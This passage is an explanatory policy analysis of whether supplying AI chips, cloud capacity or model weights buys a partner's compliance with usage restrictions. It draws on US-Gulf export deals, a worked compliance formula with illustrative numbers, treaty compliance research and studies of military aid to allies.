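# Whether sharing AI capabilities secures partners' compliance with usage restrictions

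## What these deals exchange and what counts as compliance

In a capability-sharing deal, a company or government that leads in artificial intelligence supplies another party with computing power, models or services, and that party accepts limits on its conduct in return. For example, a cloud company might offer a foreign interior ministry a large block of computing capacity if the ministry agrees to keep a rival state off the machines and not to use them for mass surveillance of its own population. The company is the provider, which controls the capability and sets the limits. The ministry is the partner, though a partner can also be a whole state, an army or a private firm. The computing capacity is the inducement, the benefit that makes the limits worth accepting. Each condition is a usage restriction, an agreed limit on what the partner does with the capability, who may use it or where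 it may go.

Many deals are sales with conditions attached. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US government allowed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, based in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The inducement was permission to buy. The partner can also offer something of value. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an earlier round of approvals for the Emirates, which covered only American companies such as Oracle, followed an Emirati promise to invest in the United States. A provider's leverage therefore depends on how much better off the partner is with the chips than without them, and the sale price is a poor guide to that.

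### What changes hands

AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run large models, and data centres link thousands of them into clusters. Chips installed on the partner's territory are within its physical reach, even if the provider still owns and operates them. With a hosted service, the provider controls the machines, and the partner can send data or questions over a network and get results back for as long as the provider keeps the account open. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider.

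A deal for one of these can end up giving the partner another. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a study of American policy on AI exports, reported the worry that a state hosting a foreign data centre would find it easier to steal the model weights stored there.

### Limits on access, on use and on wider conduct

Access limits name the people, companies or countries that must not obtain the capability. In 2024 the US government licensed the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on a US list of restricted parties. Such limits are routine. *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*, from the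 Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, lists a bar on resale or transfer without government permission. An access limit fails through diversion, when chips, access or technology pass to a party the deal excludes, for example through a reseller, a shell company or a borrowed password. Diversion can also happen without the partner's intent, through theft or a bribed technician, so deals add duties to guard buildings and report incidents.

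Use limits govern what an authorised user does. In the invented deal, the ministry's own staff could breach them by running a surveillance programme under their normal logins, on machines that never leave the room. To find that breach, the provider has to know what a computation was for, and facial recognition works in much the same way whether it is finding a missing child or following a protester home. "Mass" surveillance also has no natural threshold, so the ministry can dispute, sincerely or not, that it ever crossed one. Use limits therefore give a partner ample room for both competing interpretations and unclear conduct. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of research on why states keep their agreements, observed that treaties often permit a range of readings and that the conduct of those bound by them is often "intentionally ambiguous, dilatory,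 or confusing".

Providers can also demand conduct unrelated to how a partner uses the capability. Winter-Levy listed several concessions that Washington might seek in exchange for computing power, including distance from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, an end to joint military exercises with China, votes at the United Nations and access to military bases. Many of these are easier to observe than the purpose of a computation. A UN vote is public, and an inspector can walk through a server hall looking for Huawei equipment. A partner may meet such demands before delivery, as G42 reportedly did when it divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei technology while Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship components for their partnership. But a partner that meets a demand to win a delivery can go back on it once the delivery is complete, unless the provider still has something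 to withhold.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, combined all of these. It let Emirati government agencies and a list of named companies receive advanced chips without individual licences. The approval for agencies did not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, and existing restrictions on particular end uses and end users stayed in force. The rule also gave G42 and a second Emirati company, Core42, until 6 April 2027 to become US companies or apply again, a condition on the firms' legal identity rather than on where the chips are located.

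### Who can enforce a limit

A company that sells on its own account can enforce usage restrictions through its contract and its control over the product. It can suspend a hosted service, refuse the next order or sue, but it has no power to search a ministry's offices.

A state with export control laws decides whether the goods leave, and it can later withdraw its permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, which sets out American licensing rules, covers revoking and suspending licences as well as issuing them. A state can also post officials abroad, as the bureau does with its export control officer in the Emirates.

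Many AI deals in the Gulf fall between these two cases, with a company acting under a state's licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application, and the applicant must tell the end users which conditions apply to them. The state therefore binds the company by law, while the company binds the partner by contract. If the ministry in the example broke its limits, the state could act against the company, block further exports or put the ministry on a restricted list. But the company deals with the ministry every day, and it may lose a customer if it reports violations.

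This arrangement also produces two separate records of compliance, Microsoft's and its Emirati customers', which are easy to confuse. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, credited the company's Emirati licences to "the substantial work we did" to meet their security conditions, in a statement quoted by Middle East Eye. Smith was describing Microsoft's own conduct towards the US government, so other evidence is needed to show whether its Emirati customers keep their limits.

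### What a clean record can hide

Simmons, following the political scientist Oran Young, defines compliance as actual behaviour that conforms to the behaviour an agreement prescribes. This definition leaves out motive, which matters to a provider because a partner might have complied anyway. Induced compliance is the part that would not have happened without the deal. An undetected breach is a violation that nobody with an interest in stopping it has found.

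The history of whaling shows how a good compliance record can mislead. For most of their existence, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, pointed out that compliance was nearly perfect because the quotas merely codified current practice. He added in a footnote that the Soviet Union might have substantially exceeded its quotas and falsified its catch reports. It had done both. Over forty years, Soviet fleets reported killing 185,778 whales in the Antarctic but actually killed at least 338,336.

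For the ministry and its surveillance clause, the possibilities look like this:

| What is going on | Without the deal | Under the deal | What the provider reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance that the deal did not cause | The ministry builds no surveillance system | It builds none | No breach found |
| Induced compliance | The ministry builds one | It builds none | No breach found |
| Undetected breach | The ministry builds one | It builds one on the provider's machines | No breach found |

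The breach can be worse than the table suggests. If the ministry could never have afforded such a system alone, the deal made possible a system that its own terms forbid.

To tell induced compliance from compliance that would have happened anyway, a provider needs evidence of what the ministry would have done without the deal, such as its earlier budgets and tenders, the conduct of similar ministries that got no offer, and what happens if access lapses for a few months. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, shows how much this evidence can change the answer. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. In yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26% of observations and non-signatories in about 76%. But among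 the states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped sharply, from 70% to 31%, about four years before they signed. Once von Stein allowed for the unmeasured factors that lead states to sign, the commitment itself appeared to constrain them little.

Her result does not carry over to chips without adjustment. The Fund gives no direct reward for signing, and it pressed members to lift their restrictions first, so she isolates the effect of the signature and not of everything the Fund did. A ministry that wants chips has a strong reason to change its conduct early. G42's break with Huawei may well be an effect of the American offer, even though it came before the licences. The sensible baseline for a capability-sharing deal is the partner's conduct before negotiations opened, because much of the inducement's effect may come before the signature.

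Finding a hidden breach takes records that the partner does not control. The Soviet whaling fleets carried national inspectors for most of the period, but those inspectors routinely ignored illegal catches. Comparing data from different countries was more effective. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko used private Soviet data on the true lengths of sperm whales caught by one factory fleet between 1960 and 1975 to check the lengths that Japan had reported from the Southern Hemisphere in the same years. The comparison suggested that the Japanese figures had been falsified, though it came too late to protect the whales. In an AI deal, the nearest equivalents to such outside records would be the provider's own usage logs, physical counts of chips against serial numbers, customs data from third countries and staff testimony.

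By that standard, a partner's assurances carry limited weight. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company's security frameworks "provide verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". The US government may be able to verify that, but outsiders would at least need to know the conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists publicising the security and reporting requirements among its policy considerations.

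Even when a partner really complies, and does so because of the deal, the provider may achieve less than it hoped. The ministry could keep every surveillance task off the provider's machines and run the same programme on someone else's. Simmons separates compliance from effectiveness because parties can faithfully keep a poorly designed agreement while the problem that prompted it remains unchanged.

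### Identifying a core interest in advance

Some restrictions require a partner to abandon an aim it would give up for almost nothing else. According to Simmons's summary, realist scholars of international relations think prior agreements are highly unlikely to restrain states that are pursuing important interests. This claim is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that an interest was important is that the state broke an agreement to pursue it.

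A usable test for a core interest has to look at what the partner did before the deal. On this test, a core interest is an aim that the partner was already making large sacrifices to pursue, such as survival in a war or control of its own forces. The sacrifices may be money, casualties, sanctions or lost trade.

The closest precedent in the research on treaties is *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), in which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states keep most treaties because most treaties ask for little, much as a school orchestra short of rehearsal time avoids embarrassment by choosing easier music. They measure difficulty by depth, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Where there is no trustworthy estimate of what states would have done, they suggest using the status quo at signature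 or the trend of the preceding years, though they concede that both are crude. The same records from before the deal can inform both depth and the core-interest test, which instead concerns how much the partner was already giving up to do the opposite of what the deal requires.

One version of the interior ministry had spent heavily on surveillance for a decade and carried on after foreign governments imposed sanctions over it. Another had run a small pilot and dropped it when money got tight. Surveillance is a core interest for the first ministry and, on this evidence, not for the second. If the second ministry signs the deal and then breaks the surveillance clause, the cause is probably something else, such as a vague definition, weak monitoring, or a correct guess that the provider would never cut off a paying customer. Whether a partner gains from complying depends on these factors as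 well as on how badly it wants what the deal forbids. So a failed deal does not by itself prove that a core interest was at stake, nor does a deal that holds prove that none was. The first ministry may be keeping the clause only because it has other machines it can use for surveillance.

The test can miss aims that matter to a partner. If nobody has ever challenged a government's command of its army, the government has sacrificed nothing to defend it, but would still resist strongly if a supplier tried to interfere. A war can also start after a contract is signed, and an aim the partner spent little on in the year it signed can become the one it spends most on. A provider can address the second problem by repeating the assessment when circumstances change, using what the partner spends and suffers outside the deal. For the first, the provider has to judge how the partner would react to a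 demand that no one has yet made.

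## Working out whether compliance pays the partner

Once the interior ministry has signed its deal and the machines are running, it chooses each year whether to comply with the surveillance clause. Some officials will comply simply because they agreed to. But a provider deciding how much to offer, or how closely to monitor the ministry, also needs to know whether the ministry would comply if it considered only its own advantage.

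### The compliance condition

Let b be the value to the ministry of a year of access, and let a be the yearly value of its outside option, which is what it would use if access ended, perhaps a rival's cloud or an open model on its own servers. A breach brings an extra gain of g in the year it happens. The provider finds the breach with probability p. If it does, it ends access with probability q, its cut-off credibility. The ministry gives next year a weight of δ (delta) relative to this year, so at δ = 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year counts for 90 now.

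Losing access does not cost the ministry the whole of b, because it falls back on a. It costs b − a a year, starting the year after the breach. Adding up those future years with their shrinking weights gives (b − a)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals δ(b − a)/(1 − δ). The ministry suffers this loss only if the provider both finds the breach and acts on it, so the expected loss is p·q times that sum. Compliance pays if the gain from a breach is no larger:

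g ≤ p·q·δ(b − a)/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the largest temptation at which the partner still does better by complying. This limit is the same whether a ministry plans to break the clause once or every year until it loses access.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) similarly proves that two parties who deal with each other indefinitely will both keep a contract if a breach would end their cooperation and they are patient enough. The proof assumes that breaches are detected. When detection is uncertain, the condition above requires δ to be at least g/(g + p·q(b − a)), so the partner has to be more patient when monitoring is worse.

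These numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter. Suppose a year of access is worth 100 to the ministry and its outside option is worth 60. The provider finds three breaches in ten and would end access over half of those it finds, and δ is 0.9. If the ministry lost access for good, it would lose 0.9 × 40 ÷ 0.1 = 360 in value. Its chance of losing access after a breach is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the ceiling is 0.15 × 360 = 54. The ministry would therefore run a surveillance programme worth 60 on the provider's machines, but not one worth 50.

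| Change from the starting values | Ceiling on g |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| A rival's offer raises the outside option to 95 | 6.75 |
| The provider would act on only one discovered breach in ten (q = 0.1) | 10.8 |
| The partner's leader may soon lose office (δ = 0.5) | 6 |
| The provider suspends access for one year instead of ending it | 5.4 |
| The provider finds six breaches in ten (p = 0.6) | 108 |

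A provider can easily miss a rival's offer. The ministry gets the same service as before and may not have changed its conduct yet, but it would now lose only 5 a year if the service ended. A low δ can be just as hard to see, because it often comes from politics. If a minister has an even chance of being out of office next year and cares about access only while in office, his δ is at most 0.5, however prudent he is with the budget.

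Because p and q multiply, better monitoring cannot make up for weak resolve. If the provider would act on only one in ten of the breaches it discovered, catching every breach would raise the ceiling only to 36.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. The pause can last only while each country gains at least as much from it as it spends on monitoring the other closely enough to deter secret progress. In his main example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures describe a scenario and can't be used to estimate how long a cloud contract would last, but the mechanism is relevant to such a contract. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance brings benefits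 sooner, and terms that deterred a breach at signing later stop doing so. A provider should therefore redo the calculation as the technology changes, even if the partner's conduct has not.

### A provider that may withdraw anyway

The calculation so far assumes that a compliant partner always keeps its access. Suppose instead that each year the provider has a probability w of withdrawing from a partner that has done nothing wrong, for example because a new government changes its export policy or the company drops the product. A future year of access then counts only if the provider is still there to supply it, so δ(1 − w) replaces δ throughout. With w = 0.2, the weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the ceiling from 54 to about 15.4. A breach is as likely to be punished as before, but the partner loses less by being cut off because it might have lost access anyway.

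*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear coercion, describes a closely related problem that it calls the assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to make its threats believable can make its promise to spare a compliant target less believable. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay however much they complied, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the notation above, w had reached 1 and the ceiling had dropped to zero. South Africa's leaders reached a similar view in the 1980s, because the sanctions they faced were also meant to end apartheid and would continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons.

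Those governments faced sanctions, whereas the ministry stands to lose a benefit. The book's reasoning and remedies still apply, because in both cases the target asks what compliance will spare it. A coercer can separate its demands, so that meeting one brings relief from the punishment tied to it. It can also show that it controls the other parties who might impose the punishment. The second remedy is difficult for a cloud company working under an export licence, because its own government can end the supply over a quarrel that involves neither the company nor the ministry.

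A provider could go further and give up the power to withdraw access. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not exploit an overwhelming lead in AI, separates costly signals of intent from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make the feared conduct difficult or impossible. In a capability-sharing deal, a foreclosure guarantee would protect a compliant partner from being cut off, but it would also weaken the provider's ability to punish a partner that broke the rules. If a guarantee reduced w from 0.2 to zero but also reduced q from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling would fall from 15.4 to 10.8. A narrower promise would work better, for instance that access ends only after an independent panel has found a breach. The provider's record also matters because, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, power and a reputation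 for restraint determine whether a target believes such promises.

### How a reward becomes a threat

The condition treats access as something the partner could lose, although the deal first offered it as a gain. *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (Baldwin, 1971) explains this change by defining rewards and punishments relative to what the recipient expected, so a $100 bonus is not a reward to someone who was counting on $200. Chips are a reward to a ministry that expected none. But after running its payroll and border checks on them for three years, the ministry expects to have them, and taking them away is a punishment.

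A promise burdens its maker most when it succeeds, because the maker must then deliver the reward, whereas a threat does so most when it fails and has to be carried out. Threats therefore look less burdensome. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* starts from this apparent advantage in domestic law, then argues that rewards can sometimes be superior. A capability-sharing deal involves both burdens. The provider must supply the benefit every year to a partner that complies, even one that would have complied without it. If the provider ends access, it loses revenue and perhaps the customer to a rival, which gives the partner a reason to doubt that q is high.

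Rewards have an advantage over threats in monitoring. Baldwin argued that a partner facing only a threat has no reason to comply if it can hide what it does, whereas one hoping for a reward has some reason to show what it has done. He thought checks were still needed, because the partner can forge the evidence. A provider can use this difference by releasing each new batch of capacity only after the ministry has shown that it followed the rules on the last one, instead of delivering everything and then looking for breaches.

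Rewards also encourage new demands. Baldwin reasoned that if a man is known for buying off his opponents, other people have an incentive to become his opponents. He cited the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had reason to keep a communist threat alive at home to qualify for American aid. A neighbouring ministry that watched the surveillance deal might start a pilot programme just to be rewarded for closing it. Baldwin offered all these ideas as hypotheses to test. He drew them largely from deduction and other disciplines, and had gathered no systematic evidence from politics.

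Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, asked why states do not buy more concessions from one another. He argues first that such trades are hard to make because often neither side can observe exactly what the other has done, no court will enforce the bargain, and whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back. He also argues that democracies find it easier to make believable promises and harder to hide what they do. In American data from 1950 to 1992, offers of aid to democracies failed less often.

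Between adversaries, he argued, the receiver is keen to accept and most of the reluctance comes from the giver, which worries that the benefit will strengthen an opponent in the next dispute. France refused to lend to Germany before the First World War for that reason. Givers therefore tend to threaten adversaries first and offer inducements only when the threats have failed. The receiver worries about the concession, because what it gives up may later become leverage against it. A government that hosts foreign computing equipment might have both worries about its supplier's inspectors, who can check for misuse but also learn how its ministries work.

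### When a larger gift helps

A more generous deal is stronger if nothing else changes. For example, raising b from 100 to 150 raises the ceiling from 54 to 121.5. In practice, other values often change when b does.

A gift delivered up front does not raise the ceiling, because the ministry keeps it whether or not it complies. Only benefits that the provider can still withhold count towards b, so a modest annual upgrade can do more for compliance than a large first shipment. A gift can also improve the ministry's outside option, a, by training its engineers or helping it build its own systems. If a richer package raised b to 120 and a to 85, the ceiling would fall to 47.25. A bigger contract also hurts the provider more to cancel, which can lower q. If b rose to 150 but q fell to 0.2, the ceiling would be 48.6, lower than under the smaller deal.

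Sometimes the extra capability itself makes breaking the restrictions more tempting. A surveillance programme worth 50 to the ministry on a small cluster might be worth 130 on a large one, which would exceed even the ceiling of 121.5.

South Korea's nuclear programme in the 1970s shows the difference between what a partner already has and what it still expects. Drezner recounts that in 1971 Washington agreed to $1.5 billion in military aid over five years to calm South Korean fears about the withdrawal of American troops. Seoul still pursued nuclear weapons. When the Americans found out, they declined to offer more and instead threatened to stop loans and guarantees worth about $500 million, military aid and the sale of a reactor. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a plant that could have produced material for bombs. The 1971 aid is a poor test of whether gifts secure restraint,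 because it was meant to reassure Seoul. But money and nuclear technology were still flowing four years later, so the United States had something to take away.

A larger gift works best when it arrives continuously, the partner cannot store or copy it, and it is of little use for the forbidden purpose. It can also offset a rival's bid. If the outside option rises to 95, raising b to 135 restores the original gap of 40 and the ceiling of 54, but requires providing 35 more each year. Providers acting together could also widen the gap by lowering the outside option. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal by Trager and others for an international body that would certify states against common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the main suppliers joined, a partner that lost one of them would have fewer alternatives.

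### Two ways a core interest defeats a deal

A crisis can push g beyond what the provider can realistically match. Suppose an insurgency breaks out, and tracking its members on the provider's machines becomes worth 500 to the ministry. Perfect enforcement, with certain detection and a certain cut-off, would not be enough, because the ceiling would be only 360. At the original 15% risk of losing access, the provider would have to raise b from 100 to about 430. A government that doubts it will survive the year also discounts the future more heavily. At δ = 0.5, the ceiling under perfect enforcement drops to 40, and at the original risk b would have to be nearly 3,400.

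In other deals, outside control is itself a burden, even in quiet years. If k is the yearly burden on the ministry of having a foreign company's inspectors and rules inside its systems, the value at stake is b − k − a. With k = 30, the ceiling falls from 54 to 13.5. Once k passes 40, the ministry is better off without the deal, so it either refuses or signs intending to evade the checks. More inspection can also lower the ceiling. If a stricter regime doubled p to 0.6 but raised k from near zero to 25, the ceiling would fall from about 54 to 40.5.

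North Korea in 1994 showed signs of both. The United States was threatening sanctions over its nuclear programme, which Drezner estimates would have cost North Korea between 3.6% and nearly 7% of its economic output, depending on who took part, compared with 3.4% for South Korea in 1975. North Korea held out longer than South Korea had, even though the threat was heavier. It feared that international inspections would give its enemies valuable information about its defences, and Paul Bracken, a scholar whom Drezner quotes, thought the survival of the state drove the dispute. The crisis ended in a deal that promised North Korea two civilian reactors and fuel oil, worth about $5 billion, and put off the most important inspections for years.

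Two cases are too few to isolate the cause. South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, and Drezner attributes the contrast to how much future conflict each government expected. He also reports signs that North Korea would have made some concessions under sanctions, but says Washington wanted full compliance. Even so, the comparison is evidence against judging a deal only by how much the partner stands to lose.

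If the partner objects to outside control, the provider can look for a check that reveals less, such as counting the machines without reading the files on them. Adjusting the check won't help if the danger is that the partner will stop complying in a crisis. In that case, the provider should decide before delivery whether it could accept the clause failing in wartime.

### Rewards and penalties in a race

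*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a different setting, in which developers race for a large prize and try to influence each other. Safe developers take precautions that lower their payoff in every round, and they advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed s, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. In the simulations, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the results show which habits spread through a population rather than what a calculating partner would choose.

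In Han and colleagues' model, if unsafe developers are 50% faster than safe ones, safe conduct spreads by itself once the risk of disaster exceeds about 78%. Below about 33%, the group does better by taking the risk. Between those levels, everyone would gain from safety but unsafe conduct spreads. For this middle range, the researchers let safe developers give up some of their own speed to either slow down unsafe developers or speed up other safe ones. Penalties usually reduced unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards did. But when the risk was low, strong penalties, unlike rewards, also suppressed development that would have benefited the group. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unclear.

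The model has no outside option and no provider who can end access, so it cannot supply values for the compliance condition, but one of its results is a useful warning. Starting safe and then copying the other side's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it made no difference here. Letting unsafe developers be caught and lose that round's earnings did not change the results either. The prize at the end is worth far more than anything earned along the way. A partner that believes it is in such a race has a very large g, and yearly access may be worth little by comparison. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, because the threat of racing later can give both a reason to hold back now.

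### What the condition leaves out

The analysis so far treats the ministry as a single decision-maker, but its security directorate might collect the whole gain from a breach while the tax office and the hospitals bear most of the loss. If the directorate bears only 5 of the 40 lost each year after a cut-off, its ceiling is 6.75, even though the government as a whole would want the clause kept. Sometimes the people who sign an agreement cannot deliver at all. Drezner notes that in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, the United States offered inducements to Iranian moderates who claimed influence over the militias holding American hostages in Lebanon. The moderates could say they had applied pressure however many hostages were released.

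Partners can also breach restrictions gradually. A single unauthorised search might be worth only 5 to the ministry, but if the provider has a 2% chance of noticing it and a 20% chance of then ending a large contract over it, the ceiling for that breach is 1.44. A deal that would stop a national surveillance system can therefore fail to stop the small searches that grow into one. Iraq's concessions followed a similar logic. According to *When Do Threats Work?*, they consistently matched what Baghdad thought its opponents already knew.

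Disputed wording and ambiguous evidence weaken the condition because a provider may see a breach where none took place, as well as miss a real one. In 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test after detecting seismic activity in the Kara Sea, and it maintained the accusation for several months until outside experts ruled out a nuclear blast. If the provider wrongly finds a breach in one compliant year in ten and reacts as it would to a real one, the ceiling falls from 54 to about 25, because complying no longer reliably protects the partner's access. Few limits on computer use are clear enough to avoid this problem. Drezner observes that inducements do avoid it when they buy something unmistakable, as when the United States agreed in 1961 to give Haiti $5 million in airport facilities in return for its vote to expel Cuba from the Organization of American States.

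Reputation can make a deal stronger than it looks from the formula. Other providers may refuse to sell to a partner that has cheated one of them, so the partner stands to lose more from a breach. The provider has a reputation too, and if it overlooks a breach by a favoured customer, every other partner can lower its estimate of q.

The hardest omission to repair is that people refuse to trade some things, whatever they are offered. Baldwin recalled that when North Korea seized the American ship Pueblo, it was unthinkable for President Johnson to offer to buy it back, because national honour was at stake. Officials may reject an inspection clause for the same reason, and others may keep a promise even when they would gain more by breaking it. If officials reject the clause on principle, raising b will not change their minds, and the provider has to rewrite the clause or give up the deal.

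## Setting a starting estimate from military aid

AI deals are too new for anyone to have measured most of the values in the compliance condition, but a provider still needs a starting estimate before it looks at a particular partner. Military aid can provide that estimate. Governments have armed, funded and fought alongside weaker partners for decades while asking for something in return, and researchers have counted how often the partners complied.

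### How often local allies did as asked

The closest thing to a base rate comes from *Why Allies Rebel* (Elias, 2020), a study of wars in which a foreign army helped a local government fight insurgents. Barbara Elias, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, chose nine conflicts in which the intervening power lost at least a thousand troops, according to *Coercing an Ally* (Porter, 2019). For five of them, she examined thousands of government documents: American records on Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, Soviet records on Afghanistan and Indian records on Sri Lanka. She identified 460 specific policy requests from the foreign power to its local partner and coded whether the partner complied and what conditions it faced. For the other four wars, including Cuba's in Angola and Syria's in Lebanon, she relied on secondary histories and outside observers such as American intelligence agencies.

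Local partners complied with about a third of the requests, complied partly with another third, and left the rest unfulfilled. Elias found this split consistent across the wars, and had already called the consistency "remarkable" in *The Critical Ally* (2013), the dissertation behind the book. A rate that holds for American, Soviet and Indian patrons is a better starting point than one drawn from a single alliance. But it averages requests of very different difficulty, so it is little help in predicting compliance with any one of them.

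The records also come from the patron's side, and officials there probably wrote more about requests that partners resisted than about those they granted easily. That would make partners look more defiant than they were. But officials who wanted to report progress had a motive to count partial compliance as full compliance. Elias's choice of wars matters more than either problem, because a power that has lost a thousand soldiers in a country finds it hard to leave, and its local partner knows that.

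Partners' compliance had little effect on the outcome of the wars. Elias argues that this was because the patrons' advice was not always good, and because stronger partners could fight insurgents well while resisting what their patrons wanted, as Sri Lanka did. A more capable partner can more easily carry out a patron's request, but it also needs the patron less.

### When shared interests reduce cooperation

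Elias argues that a partner's compliance depends on whether it wants the same thing as its patron and whether the patron needs the partner to get it done. She adds two other influences, the partner's capacity to carry out the request and the presence of an acute threat from the insurgents.

*The Critical Ally* describes two ways a local government may respond when its foreign patron can act without it. Suppose both governments want rebels cleared from a highway. If the patron's army can clear it alone, the local government can save its own troops and still get a safe road. Shared interests then lead to free-riding, in which one party benefits from another's effort. Now suppose the patron wants to arm village militias that the local government distrusts, and can do so alone. The local government then has a reason to join in, because staying out would leave it with no say over who gets the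 guns. The same reasoning implies that when the patron cannot act alone, the local government will tend to carry out the requests it likes and block those it dislikes.

In a separate article on 144 American requests in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, Elias found that local allies were likely to free-ride 45% of the time, even though the United States had explicitly asked them to contribute. The likelihood depended on whether the larger ally could exclude them from the benefit. For instance, a patron can exclude a local government from a training programme more easily than from the benefits of a safer capital.

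An AI provider could face both patterns in the same building. The provider and the interior ministry both want to protect the chips from theft, so the ministry may neglect security if the provider pays for its own guards. They disagree about surveillance, but if the provider can block surveillance tasks by itself, the ministry has a reason to help write the rules, since the provider will otherwise write them alone. Being able to act alone therefore puts the provider in a strong position on the surveillance rules, but it may have to make access conditional on the ministry doing its share of the security work.

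### More aid and less cooperation

Elias's count covers requests and does not show whether a more generous patron gets more in return. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011) examined that question for American aid in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*. They measured cooperation with events data, which score governments' reported actions toward one another by how friendly or hostile they are. They also controlled for how similar each recipient's preferences were to those of the United States, to avoid attributing existing friendships to aid.

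Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* describes the three theories the researchers compared. Under "arms for influence", cooperation rises with aid. Under "lonely superpower", recipients defy the United States to avoid looking like its puppets. Under "reverse leverage", a large aid budget suggests the United States badly needs the recipient, perhaps for bases, oil or intelligence. The recipient can then take the money and ignore American requests, because it may find another source of weapons more easily than the United States can find another country in the right place.

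The data, which cover 1990 to 2004, fitted reverse leverage best. With limited exceptions, more military aid was associated with significantly less cooperation, and governments that received aid cooperated less than those that received none. Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid grew, but this was less likely among formal American allies. The United States also failed to use aid as a reward, since aid tended to fall after a recipient cooperated and often rose after it became less cooperative.

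The summary for policymakers does not report the size of the effect. Even an exact figure would measure change in a general cooperation score, which cannot be converted into the chance that a partner will comply with a particular clause. Individual cases also differ widely. After a huge increase in American aid, Georgia sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq, while many observers believe that Pakistan passed some of the billions it received to extremist groups.

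### Whether the aid causes the defiance

Military aid may go to governments that were already uncooperative, in which case aid would be associated with defiance without causing it. The finding that aid rose after defiance suggests that some of it did go to such governments. To address this problem, Sullivan and her colleagues used three kinds of statistical model. Simultaneous equations jointly estimate the effect of aid on cooperation and the effect of cooperation on aid. Cross-sectional time series follow many countries over many years. Heckman selection models account for the fact that the countries receiving aid are not a random sample.

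These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Simultaneous equations can separate the two directions of influence only if something changes aid without changing cooperation by another route, and such things are rare in foreign policy. The United States may also give the most aid when it is asking for the most, in which case generous aid would coincide with refusals because the requests were harder. The study is good evidence that large aid budgets do not reliably buy cooperation, but weaker evidence that a given recipient would have cooperated more if it had received less.

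If aid does weaken cooperation, one way it may do so is through moral hazard, where protection against a problem reduces the incentive to end it. In *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, Bapat (2011) built a game-theoretic model of a government that receives aid only while terrorists operate on its territory. Defeating them would end the aid, so the government has little reason to do it quickly. Baldwin had raised a similar suspicion about aid against communism, but Bapat tested his model on terrorism data from 1997 to 2006 and reports that the results support it.

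In his account, the donor still benefits because the aid keeps the terrorist groups out of power. A government that settled with them would also lose its aid, which discourages negotiation. A donor could therefore have a sound reason to keep paying for a group's disarmament for years, even if it never happens.

Yemen appears to fit this pattern. After the United States cut its aid in 2005, President Saleh probably concluded that without al-Qaeda, Yemen was just another poor country, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015). Militants then made a series of mysterious escapes from Yemeni prisons, and Saleh struck amnesty deals with their leaders. A Yemeni official later said of failed attacks on American airliners that they "were a blessing for us". The remark shows that his government valued American alarm, but it does not prove that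 anyone let the militants escape to cause it.

Brekhov's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (May 2026) offers a rival explanation, in which aid works as insurance by helping to steady the recipient's income. He models conditional aid as an unwritten agreement between two governments that deal with each other indefinitely. The agreement covers how the recipient divides both its own money and the donor's across areas of security.

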